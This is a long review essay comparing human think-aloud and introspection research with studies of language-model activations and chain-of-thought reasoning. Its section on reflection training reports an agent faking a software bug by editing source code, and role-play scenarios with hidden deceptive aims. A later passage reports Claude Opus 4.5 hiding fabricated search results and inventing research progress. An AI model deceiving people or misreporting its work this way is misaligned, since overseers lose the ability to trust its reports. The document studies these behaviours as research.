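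The choice of problems is a larger concern. The last two experiments used the three insight problems that had shown the biggest effect of verbalising in the first two. New students still did worse on them when talking, so the effect was not just a fluke of the earlier data. But the 35-point gap is weak evidence about insight problems in general.

Later experiments have mostly not found that thinking aloud interferes with insight in particular. Fleck and Weisberg (2004) used Duncker's candle problem, in which people have to fix a candle to a wall by realising that a box of tacks can serve as a shelf. Thinking aloud did not make people less likely to solve it. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010) compared insight and ordinary problems, some verbal and some spatial. Thinking aloud did more harm on spatial problems than on verbal ones, whether or not the problems required insight.

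That pattern fits Ericsson and Simon's account better than Schooler and colleagues', because finding words for shapes and positions takes time, and people who run out of time solve fewer problems. But lost time doesn't fully explain the 1993 results, since the students who solved an insight problem while talking took about as long as those who solved it in silence. *Tell Us What You Really Think*, a study of a test made up of trick questions, says that modern think-aloud methods have overcome interference on insight problems, but the third and fourth experiments of 1993 already used those methods. Most likely, talking can block some solutions, though less often than the original choice of problems suggested, and whether a problem needs a sudden idea is a poor guide to whether talking will interfere with solving it.

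The standard method includes a prompt to keep talking, which could disrupt people's thinking. Durkin noticed in 1937 that people thinking aloud usually fell silent just before a solution came to them. Ericsson and Simon expect people to fall silent when they have nothing to report, and in principle this keeps talking from disrupting their thinking. In the 1993 experiments, however, the experimenter asked people to go on talking after 15 seconds of silence. None of those experiments varied the prompt, so its effect is unknown.

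### Giving reasons for what you like

Explaining their moves made people better at the Tower of Hanoi, but explaining their preferences seems to have worked less well in a series of experiments by Timothy Wilson. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts (average correlation 0.11) than students who just tasted and rated (0.55).

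In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. As in the first study, analysing their reasons moved students away from expert opinion, and so did rating every feature of every course. Wilson and Schooler think that students who analysed their reasons gave weight to poor ones, while students who rated everything came to see less difference between good and bad courses.

But a student who disagrees with a panel of jam experts hasn't made a mistake, because people can like different jams. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) therefore tested whether people were happy with their own choices. They showed 43 women two posters of paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous posters, such as one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the women wrote about why they liked or disliked each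 poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then rated the posters and, seemingly as an afterthought, was allowed to take one home without the experimenter seeing which.

Twenty of the 21 women who had not given reasons chose a poster of a painting (95%), compared with 14 of the 22 who had (64%). About three and a half weeks later, a caller asked whether they still had the poster, had it on the wall and meant to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. On a scale combining these answers, the women who had given reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied. When they chose their posters, they had rated them as highly as the other women rated theirs, so the regret seems to have developed afterwards.

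Wilson and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people give whatever reasons are easiest to put into words. Someone may enjoy a Monet without knowing why, but when asked for a reason, she says that a haystack is a dull subject. She believes this for a while and chooses accordingly. At home, the reason fades and she prefers the Monet again.

This is less convincing because the regret was not confined to women who switched to a humorous poster. Among the women who made the usual choice of a painting, those who had given reasons were also less satisfied later. Perhaps some of them took the Monet when they would otherwise have preferred the Van Gogh. But writing about a picture's faults could also make someone like it less from then on, without any earlier taste returning. The study is too small to separate these explanations, as the caller reached only six women who had given reasons and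 chosen a humorous poster.

Later studies support the general idea without repeating either experiment exactly. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) found that basketball fans predicted the winners of games less accurately after analysing their reasons. McMackin and Slovic (2000) had people predict how much others would like some advertisements and estimate facts such as the length of a river. Giving reasons made people less accurate about the advertisements and more accurate about the facts. This helps explain why giving reasons can worsen judgements of jam but improve performance on the Tower of Hanoi. Having to state reasons makes people use the considerations they can put into words, which helps when those are the ones that matter but may lead people to use the wrong ones when much of what matters is hard to state.

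Knowledge probably reduces the harm, as it did for the trained wine tasters in the experiments on verbal overshadowing. In a study of political attitudes, Wilson, Kraft and Dunn (1989) found that analysing their reasons changed the views of people who knew little about politics, but not of those who knew a lot. The reasons that knowledgeable people gave tended to agree with the attitudes they already held.

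### Reports that are only a number

Even a single rating can change how people perform a task. In memory experiments, psychologists often ask people for a "judgement of learning", a rating of how likely they are to remember a pair of words later. Double, Birney and their colleagues combined the studies that compared people who made these judgements with people who did not. Making the judgements slightly improved memory for related pairs, such as "bread" and "butter", and had no effect on memory for unrelated pairs.

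There are two competing explanations. Soderstrom and colleagues (2015) think that people judge a pair by how closely its words are related, and that noticing the relation helps them recall the second word later. Mitchum and colleagues (2016) think that people change their goals. In five experiments, they found that making judgements worsened memory for unrelated pairs when the list also contained related ones, but only when people controlled their own study time. People seem to have spent their time on the easy pairs after realising which ones were hard. The explanations could both be true, because people could notice how the words in a pair are related and also change how long they study it.

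Rating one's confidence can also affect reasoning. In a 2017 study, Double and Birney had students rate their confidence after each Raven's matrices problem. These students did better than students who gave no ratings, and took no longer. In a second experiment, with older adults, the ratings helped people who were confident of their reasoning ability and harmed those who were not, even after the researchers controlled for how well each person actually reasoned.

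They then tested whether the effect requires people to reflect on their own answers. Some participants instead rated how confident they were that two squares were the same colour, a judgement unrelated to the matrices. The effect still appeared, but it disappeared when the irrelevant rating left out the word "confident". It was also weaker when people were asked how "likely" an answer was to be right. So at least part of the effect comes from repeatedly reminding people of what they already think of themselves, including any doubts about their ability.

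People who had rated their confidence in each answer were also less accurate when they judged their overall performance afterwards, and their judgements stayed closer to the predictions they had made before they started. Much of this evidence comes from one pair of researchers and one type of reasoning test. In other experiments, on general knowledge and on finding a word that links several others, confidence ratings had little or no effect.

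### Naming a feeling

In a brain-scanning study, Lieberman and colleagues (2007) showed 30 people photographs of faces with strong expressions. Participants chose either a word for the emotion, such as "angry" or "scared", or a name that fitted the sex of the face. The amygdala, a region that responds strongly to threatening or emotional sights, was less active when they chose the emotion word. A region at the front right of the brain was more active, and people with a larger increase there tended to have a larger drop in amygdala activity.

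Psychologists call naming an emotion affect labelling. The experiment that found less activity in the amygdala during labelling doesn't prove that naming your own emotions calms you down, though popular accounts often treat it as proof. People labelled the emotion on somebody else's face, and less activity in the amygdala doesn't necessarily mean that they felt calmer. In 2011, Lieberman and colleagues asked people how distressed they felt. People reported less distress when they labelled unpleasant pictures than when they only looked at them. The participants had expected labelling to make them more distressed, so they probably weren't just giving the answer they thought was right.

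Naming a feeling might change how people use words like "distressed", in which case their ratings could fall while the feeling stayed the same. Physical measures avoid this problem, and they don't always agree with the ratings. Kircanski, Lieberman and Craske (2012) had 88 people who were afraid of spiders approach a live tarantula. As they approached, some described their fear in sentences that named both the feeling and the spider. A week later, their skin conductance, a measure of sweating, rose less near a spider than it did in people who had tried other methods, but they did not report less fear.

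Naming a feeling can also make it harder to change. Nook, Satpute and Ochsner (2021) showed people upsetting images and asked them either to think about each image in a less upsetting way or to accept how they felt. Both methods worked less well when people had first named their emotion. Nook and colleagues suggest that a name makes a vague feeling more definite and so harder to reinterpret. These results do not contradict the earlier studies, which asked people only to label their feelings. Labeling may ease a feeling when someone has no other way to deal with it, but interfere with a better method when they have one. None of these samples was large, and the size of the benefit in everyday life is unclear.

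### When reporting leaves the process alone

Thinking aloud is least likely to change how someone does a task when the thoughts are already in words and the speaker doesn't have to explain or sort them. Ericsson (2002) later used the same distinction to explain verbal overshadowing, contrasting the free expression of thoughts with the directed description that witnesses give of a face. The robbery experiments fit this explanation because they required people to spend five minutes describing a man's features. The gains on Raven's matrices among older adults do not fit it, so even free expression can change performance.

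The task must also leave people enough time to find the words and some free short-term memory, which a sum done in the head may not. Otherwise, they must either do the task less well or stop talking for a while. Russo and colleagues recommend telling people to put the task first and accept gaps in the report, and prompting them as little as possible. A report with gaps may still be accurate about what it covers, whereas a complete one may describe thinking that would not otherwise have happened.

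Asking people about their strategies can give them new ones. Ericsson and Simon compare asking "Did you use X as a subgoal?" with letting someone mention the subgoal unprompted. A person can easily answer "yes" to the question without remembering anything, and can also learn from it that X is worth trying next time. Schooler and colleagues saw a hint that just expecting questions can change how people work. The students who would have to write about their strategies were slightly behind even before the first interruption, although the difference was small enough to be chance.

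People's own sense that thinking aloud hindered them isn't a reliable measure of whether it did. In *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* (2025), eight of nine Chinese students who thought aloud while filling gaps in an English text felt that it had hindered them, mostly to a limited extent. However, 13 of the 17 students who worked silently while a camera tracked their eyes also felt hindered. One of them tried not to look at any word for too long because she knew the machine was recording it. Being in an experiment is itself disruptive, so students working silently in a laboratory may not be thinking quite as they would at home.

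Comparing people who think aloud with a silent group is still the best available test, and the results are sometimes reassuring. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, 201 people answered questions such as what place a runner is in after passing the person in second, and thinking aloud did not disrupt their performance. But a good comparison has to measure more than the score. Godfroid and Spino, whose work the reading study reviews, found that thinking aloud did not change how well advanced learners understood a text, but it helped them recognise new words from it later.

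Comparing the steps people take is better still, because two people can reach the same answer by different routes. Newell and Simon did this with proofs in logic. Seven people who thought aloud explored much the same correct and mistaken paths as 64 people who had worked in silence, and about as often. In 1975, Ericsson made the comparison with a puzzle in which people slide numbered tiles into order. Both groups reached the same subgoals, but the people who talked made more moves on the first few puzzles, as if they were planning less. It is unclear whether talking caused this, because they had told the experimenter which tiles to move, while the silent group had pressed keys.

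## When questions and written reasoning change a model's internal state

Asking people how they are solving a puzzle can give them a new way to solve it, and nobody can go back to inspect the thoughts they had before the question. An experimenter can inspect the activations a language model had before a question, because later text doesn't change a transformer's earlier activations. Questions and written reasoning can still change the activations that come after them, sometimes a great deal.

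### Why a report cannot overwrite an earlier state

The activation at a given position depends on the text up to that position and on nothing else:

$$h_t = f_\theta(x_{1:t})$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at position $t$, $x_{1:t}$ is the text from the first token to token $t$, and $f_\theta$ is the computation the model performs with its trained weights $\theta$. Later tokens don't appear on the right-hand side, so a report that begins at position $t+1$ cannot change $h_t$.

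The software that runs these models relies on old states staying the same when new words are added. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes how programs save what attention needs from each past token and reuse it for each new token. If old states could change, the program would have to redo the calculation for the whole conversation each time it added a token.

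When a model writes a report, attention can look up these saved states, although each layer can use only what earlier layers computed at those positions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic contrast this access with human working memory, which has no lossless store and degrades within seconds.

A model could show something like verbal overshadowing even though its earlier internal states stay fixed. In people, the words seem to compete with the visual memory rather than erase it, and competition is possible in a model too. A description adds words to the text, and later positions may attend to those words instead of the original passage or picture. An experimenter could test this in a model, though not in a person, by blocking attention to the description and seeing whether recognition recovers.

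### The same list in two orders

A prompt contains a list of fifty names and a question asking for the twenty-fifth, which is Paul Sanchez. If the list comes before the question, the model processes "Paul Sanchez" without any information that the twenty-fifth name matters. Its activations at that name may contain some information about the name's position in the list, but they cannot mark it as the answer. When the model reaches the question, it has to find the name using the activations it already computed for the list.

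If the question comes first, the model's internal state at each name can depend on it. When the model reaches "Paul Sanchez", it can mark that name as the answer, and at the end it only has to look for the mark. The architecture allows this, but a model may not do it.

The example comes from *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025). The list came before the question, and repeating the whole prompt put a second copy of the list after it. This raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. The model can also draw on the complete list as it processes each name in the second copy, so knowing the question may not explain the whole gain. Across seven models from 2025 and earlier, repetition significantly improved 47 of 70 results and worsened none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. *PARTREP* (2026) kept most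 of the benefit by repeating only the tokens that are hardest to predict from the text around them.

Putting the question before the passage can also make a model less accurate. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 small open models on reading questions with four answer options. The models got 69% right when the passage came before the question and options, and 55% when it came after them. In the second order, the model processes the options before the passage, so the options' activations contain no information about which option the passage supports. The models did about as badly with no passage at all. They could still repeat the options correctly about 95% of the time, so the drop was not caused by a failure to recall them.

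To test whether the states at the options caused the accuracy gap between the two orders, Ok and Lee copied those states from a run with the passage first into a run with the passage last. Accuracy rose by 6 points, less than half of the gap. They also blocked the options from attending to the passage when the passage came first, which cut accuracy from 69% to 42%. That is lower than the models scored with the passage last, so the blocking probably disrupted them in other ways too.

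The effect also appears in larger models. Gemini 3 Flash scored 87% in one order and 76% in the other, and step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap from about 12 points to 2. Step-by-step reasoning also halved the gap in the small models, but this is weaker evidence that it corrected the problem, because accuracy fell in both orders, with a larger drop in the better one, and Ok and Lee had also switched to a different scoring method.

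Dream, a language model that generates text by gradually refining whole blocks of tokens, lets positions within a block attend to later ones, and it showed almost no gap. FalconMamba processes text from left to right but compresses it into a running state that new text updates. In that respect it is closer to a person than a transformer is, and its gap was larger than the transformers' average.

### How a question puts a word within reach

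Gurnee and colleagues tested how a question affects Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations on a passage it reads afterward. They looked at the J-space, the small part of an activation made up of directions that each make the model more likely to say a particular word. The model read the same short passage after a question asking either for the next word or for the name of some property of the text. Since the passage was identical, any difference in the model's activations on it had to come from the question.

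In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the word itself, the model answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" was not among the leading J-space words anywhere in the passage. When asked for the part of speech, the model answered correctly, and words for "adjective" appeared at three positions. Another passage called for the past tense. "Past" appeared when the model was asked about the timing of the events, but never when it only had to continue the text.

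The model's next words suited the passage with or without the question, so the question had not taught it any grammar. It was already using the property without having the name ready. Four more passages, which tested spelling, formality, grammatical number and tone, gave much the same result. For example, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour" whether or not it had to name the dialect.

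Six examples are too few to show how often this happens, but another experiment covers eleven passages. When the model only had to continue a passage and break the lines in sensible places, the number of characters in a line was almost never in the J-space. The number appeared there when the model had to output it, and more often when the model had to output its first letter. In all of these cases, asking about a property helped create the state described in the answer. Finding "past" in the activations after asking about tense does not show that the word would have been there without the question.

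Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python. The word "python" became much more prominent in the J-space, but the instruction hardly moved a probe for real Python code. They had removed the probe's J-space component so that it measured only the rest of the activation. For three other properties, including tense and capital letters, instructions shifted the probe by no more than about one standard deviation, while text that really had the property shifted it by three to six.

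So the instruction to pretend that JavaScript is Python added a label without making the model process the code as Python. This suggests that a question doesn't necessarily change everything about how a model processes a text. But the task is an odd one, and a question that requires real analysis may change more. The reading tests suggest that it does, because information from the passage changed the options' activations in ways that affected the answers.

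### Telling a model to ignore something

Instructions can also put a word into a model's internal state when the experimenter wanted to keep it out. Gurnee and colleagues had models copy an unrelated sentence, such as "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", while following an instruction about what to think of. When the instruction was to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" was the top J-space word partway through "crookedly". With no instruction, the target word practically never appeared. It appeared more often when the prompt described the topic as irrelevant, though less often than when the prompt said to concentrate on it.

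Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the "white bear" effect, in which people who try not to think about something think about it more than people given no instruction. The comparison needs some care, because an instruction to ignore citrus fruits also mentions them, and the mention alone may have an effect. In a further test, on two of the three kinds of task, merely mentioning the topic in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as an instruction to concentrate on it.

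On those two tasks, the "ignore" prompt, which called the topic irrelevant, partly kept it out of the J-space, reducing its presence in every model compared with a prompt that only mentioned it. "Don't think about it" left the topic at about the level of a mention. The third task, silently counting the characters in a line, did not follow this pattern. Neither instruction clearly increased the topic's presence beyond the effect of mentioning it, so the results give little sign that trying to suppress a thought strengthens it.

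In a version with 40 topics, the forbidden topic appeared in nearly every trial, along with what look like signs of annoyance. Words beginning with "fail" reached the top five J-space words in 93% of trials, and "damn" did so in 82%. In the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither the "fail" words nor "damn" appeared in either model when it was told to think about the topic.

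The words may be a response to the prohibition and not to the failure, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Suppression failed so consistently that there were hardly any successes for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether the model detected its own lapse.

### Written steps as extra memory

Thinking aloud made people worse at adding three-digit numbers, probably because talking got in the way of remembering the numbers. Writing out intermediate steps can instead help a language model, which has a fixed number of layers in which to work out each token. Unlike a spoken number, a partial result that the model writes stays in the text, so the model can use it when it runs through those layers again for later tokens.

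Gurnee and colleagues tested how far written steps can replace the J-space. At each position, across a band of layers, they removed the ten strongest word directions from Sonnet 4.5's activations. The model could still classify text and answer simple factual questions, but it became much worse at tasks such as translation and multi-step reasoning. Its performance on school maths problems fell far less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold in the J-space.

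The method probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. It left alone any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply preventing the model from saying what it was about to say. A partial result is likely to be among those tokens just before the model writes it down, so the method tended to protect it then. Results that the model held without writing down had no such protection.

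A model's silent calculation, like human mental arithmetic, gets worse when a second mental task is added. When a model had to work out a problem such as $3^2 - 2$ while copying a sentence, the answer appeared among the top five J-space words in 95% of trials. This fell to 72% when the model also had to concentrate on something like citrus fruits.

### When written reasoning lowers accuracy

Writing out the steps helps only if the steps contain what matters. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu and colleagues looked for tasks where the steps would leave that out. They took candidates from research on verbal overshadowing and other cases where people do worse when they put their thinking into words. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes three human effects that also appeared in models.

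The first task was artificial grammar learning, in which people see strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings fit. They can generally do this without being able to state the rules, but they do worse when they have to explain their reasoning. The second task was recognising a face among others that fitted a similar description, and the third was learning labels for a set of examples that included exceptions. Chain of thought lowered accuracy on all three.

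The face task is the closest to the robbery experiments, but the cause cannot be quite the same. The model still has the states it computed from the picture, while the witness can no longer see the robber. If describing a face makes a model less accurate, this is probably because it relies on its own description, which helps little when it fits several faces. Exceptions may cause errors for a similar reason, since a rule the model writes to fit most of the examples will be wrong for the rest.

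Other human effects have no obvious counterpart in language models. A language model cannot taste wine, so it cannot be like the regular drinkers who could taste more than they could describe. And while talking makes people worse at mental addition, putting the steps into words helps when the partial sums stay on the page, as they do in a model's written reasoning.

Liu and colleagues' experiments date from 2024, and their scores are now out of date. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) followed up on the grammar result by testing for implicit bias. Models may learn stereotyped associations between words through the same kind of statistical learning that people use to absorb a grammar, so reasoning might disrupt both. Reasoning lowered the models' implicit bias scores, but only selectively, and the experiments found limits to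 the idea that the two effects share an explanation. Disrupting stereotyped associations may be welcome, but they could remain even when the scores fall.

Some newer models still do worse on some tasks when they reason first. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at checking for palindromes, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. *SyntaxBench* also concludes that reasoning helps models trained to reason, because DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 99.8% on finding the longest string. But that model always reasons, so it has no score without reasoning for comparison.

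In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped when a question depended on what someone meant rather than the literal wording. It hurt on some trick questions and on everyday physics, where the model sometimes replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on tasks that involve working out what other people believe, and longer reasoning again went with more failures. Harder questions probably take longer, which could explain the correlation, but limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the problem, so the reasoning itself seems to cause some of the failures. The models also tended to start from the answer options and work backwards to a justification. They did better when they had to reason first and then match their conclusion to the options, so order also matters within the model's own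 writing.

These failures look more like a solver who cannot abandon an approach after writing it down than a witness struggling to describe a face. Once an error is in the written reasoning, the model can use it at every later position in the text. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that had to look something up in an online document. In its reasoning, the model wrongly concluded that it could not access the document, so it returned a disclaimer without searching. In another case, the model had a strong prior belief and searched for confirmation of it, while the same model without the reasoning entered a neutral query and found the answer.

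Chain of thought is still useful in general. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), more reasoning usually improves performance up to a point, after which accuracy often declines. Reasoning seems to hurt on tasks where the relevant information is hard to write down, and on tasks where the first answer was already good and further writing mainly adds chances for error.

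### Training a model on what it would say if interrupted

Gurnee and colleagues found that even words a model never writes can affect its behaviour, provided that training has made it ready to write them. They call this training method counterfactual reflection training.

Researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 start work on 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training environments, then interrupted each one at a random turn with a question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get a good answer, they showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave, and had it apply them to the task in a few paragraphs. They then removed the principles and trained the model to give the same answer from the task and the question alone. The training targeted only the words of the answer, not the work before it.

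The tests contained no such interruption. In one test, the model took over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had faked one by editing the source code, and then had to write a short progress summary. Another model scored the summaries for dishonesty, from 0 for openly admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real. Across 27 of these cases, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training.

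Training made words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" more prominent in the model's J-space before it had written anything. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 176 such words, the trained model's score rose back to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. So nearly all of the improvement on this test depended on the concepts that training had put in the J-space.

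The result was less clear-cut in 100 role-play scenarios in which the model's instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to win a bigger fee. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 word directions raised it to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's score to 0.48. So some of the increase was unrelated to the training, and much of the improvement remained after the removal.

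Training a model to write a better reflection also changes how it processes the text before it, because the reflection draws on earlier positions through attention. When the model next reads a similar transcript, its updated weights produce different activations at those positions. This is consistent with the rule that later text cannot change earlier states, which applies while the weights are fixed.

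The removal test shows that the implanted concepts matter, but not that the interruptions were necessary, because training on other honest text might have put the same concepts in place. The result still matters for training models to describe themselves, because teaching a model to say that it was thinking about honesty may make the statement true by changing what the model thinks about. More accurate reports would then not prove that the model had become better at observing itself.

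### What a follow-up question adds

When someone asks a model why it gave an answer, the states behind that answer still exist, but the model computes new ones for each word of its explanation, using the question and whatever attention retrieves. Parts of the explanation may come from the original states, and others from the question, the text of the answer or general knowledge, but readers can't tell from the wording which source each part came from.

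*Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) illustrates the problem with an example from an older ChatGPT model. The model wrote that it had made a choice, but not what the choice was. Three continuations from that point gave different choices. If the model had already made a choice, all three should have given the same one.

Some evidence suggests that newer models do form a choice beforehand. Gurnee and colleagues gave models seven prompts that asked them to think of something, such as an item from a category, and keep it secret. In the version of the model trained as an assistant, the item it later named was already at or near the top of the J-space words while it was still reading the instruction. This was usually not true of the base model. However, an item could rank highly before the model had settled on it. To show that the model had settled, an experimenter would have to generate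 the answer many times from that point and get the same one.

A follow-up question can also change the concepts represented in a model's internal state. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model did not mention the allegation and reported invented research progress instead. While it was reading the results, its J-space included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". When the user asked whether it had seen them, "transparency", "honest" and "disclosure" appeared at the question mark. An explanation given at that point could reflect both the original suspicion and a concern with candour that the question had made more prominent.

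Leading questions are a particular risk with models, as they are with people. Merely mentioning a concept is often enough to put it in the J-space, so a model may be able to report a concept named in the question even if the concept wasn't in the J-space beforehand. But an experimenter can save the model's activations before asking and check them for the concept. She can also start several copies of the model from the same saved state and ask each a different question, so that no question influences the answer to another.

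## Why people and models give reasons that did not drive their choices

People's and models' explanations of a choice can draw on general knowledge as well as on the states behind the choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people explain their own behaviour mostly by relying on general ideas about why anyone would behave that way, although it feels to them like looking inward.

### The case against knowing your own reasons

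Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An experimenter can find out whether something influences people by exposing one group to it and not another.
2. When people in the first group explain what they did, they usually leave the influence out, and many deny it when asked about it directly.
3. They have not simply failed to notice it. In most of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments, people knew about both the influence and their response, and missed only the link between them.
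4. People who have only read a description of the experiment give much the same explanations as people who took part.
5. Both groups are therefore probably using the same source, which cannot be a memory of the mental process. Nisbett and Wilson think it is a stock of shared theories about what usually causes what.

On this view, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people has only asked himself why people in general enjoy parties. He uses private information only to check quickly that the people he most dislikes weren't there.

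In one experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked 81 male students to memorise a list of word pairs and then name whatever came to mind in various categories. They had chosen some of the pairs to prompt particular answers. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make a student more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. All eight prompts worked, raising the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

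When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. To check whether the students were really aware of this, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number who reported an influence by the number who had probably been influenced, which they estimated from the difference between the groups. Across the eight target words, the result ranged from 0%, meaning nobody reported the influence, to 244%, meaning more than twice as many students reported an influence as had probably been influenced.

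In a second experiment, Nisbett and Bellows compared participants with outsiders. The participants, who were women, read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much the facts had affected each rating. The outsiders did not read a file and only said how such facts would affect their opinion of someone. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

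| Rating | Readers' explanations compared with the real effects | Readers' explanations compared with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers explained their ratings of intelligence accurately, but the outsiders did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence, so nobody has to look inward to give that reason. On the other ratings, the readers' explanations barely matched the real effects, and the outsiders were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

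These correlations are less impressive than they look because each compares averages for just five facts, and a correlation based on so few points can vary widely by chance. The averages also can't show whether any particular reader understood her own rating.

People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect. In another experiment, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene. But 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the scene's impact, and those who hadn't read it predicted that it would.

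Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the experiments cannot show how often people are wrong in everyday life. They also admitted that their own predictions about what would influence the participants were generally no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### What a comparison of groups can show

Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson define causes in a way that denies people access to them. An experimenter learns what a prompt does by comparing a group that received it with a group that did not. Each participant experiences only one condition, so he cannot make that comparison.

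Suppose that in the word-pair experiment, 20 of every 100 students name Tide after learning the pair, and 10 would have named it anyway. Then 10 of the 20 may be right when they say they named it because their mother uses it, but nobody can tell which 10. The others may be partly right too, if the pair only made them more likely to name a brand they knew from home. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that people may often have been right to say that something else mattered more.

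Smith and Miller are right that a difference between groups doesn't show that any particular person's explanation is false, let alone that he could never have known the truth. But their objection doesn't show that his explanation is true, and it is weaker when an influence is strong enough to affect nearly everyone.

In an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging. Within 45 seconds, they had typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Slightly less than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found to be no help. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.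 This was a single spatial puzzle, but the hint very likely helped most of the people who solved it so soon afterwards.

The stocking experiment is more ambiguous. Fifty-two shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them. However, a shopper who called the last pair the sheerest may have been describing how it really looked to her. Position would then have changed her impression of the stockings, and that impression would have led to her choice. *Telling Just What We Know* similarly argues that sceptics wrongly expect introspection to reveal the causes of a decision process rather than the process itself. On this defence, her report is true, but it would still mislead anyone who used it to predict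 what shoppers buy.

Critics also attacked the comparison with outsiders. Smith and Miller argued that the original statistical tests on the job applicant data were inappropriate. When they reanalysed the data, they found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that similarity between participants and outsiders confounds the test. When a shared theory is correct, a person who looks inward and a person who guesses will give the same answer, so the comparison can't detect introspection. Cases where both groups are wrong are therefore better evidence for Nisbett and Wilson than cases where both are right. Smith and Miller recommended that researchers ask when people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they do.

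### Reasons for choosing the other face

A more direct test would catch an individual giving a reason that cannot have driven their choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) did this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. In three of the pairs, he used a hidden card to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

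People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including every later sign of detection, the figure was no more than 26%. Even with unlimited time and two quite different faces, people noticed no more than 27% of swaps at the time. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too embarrassed to say so.

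Some of the reasons were clearly invented, because they referred to a feature that only the substituted face had. For example, a person who had chosen a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Other reasons still fitted the original choice, as when someone was shown a solemn woman in the swapped photograph and praised her smile. Three judges, who did not know which photographs had been swapped, rated the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty. On average, their ratings did not differ between reasons for real choices and reasons for choices that people had not made.

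The judges might have missed subtler differences, so Johansson, Hall and colleagues compared the wording by computer in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006). They collected new explanations from 80 people and encouraged some of them to talk for up to a minute, in case invented reasons ran out sooner. After removing the swaps that people had detected and some unusable recordings, they had 163 explanations of swapped choices and 228 of real ones. They counted types of words and also used latent semantic analysis, which compares texts by the contexts in which their words usually appear. They found very few differences with either method.

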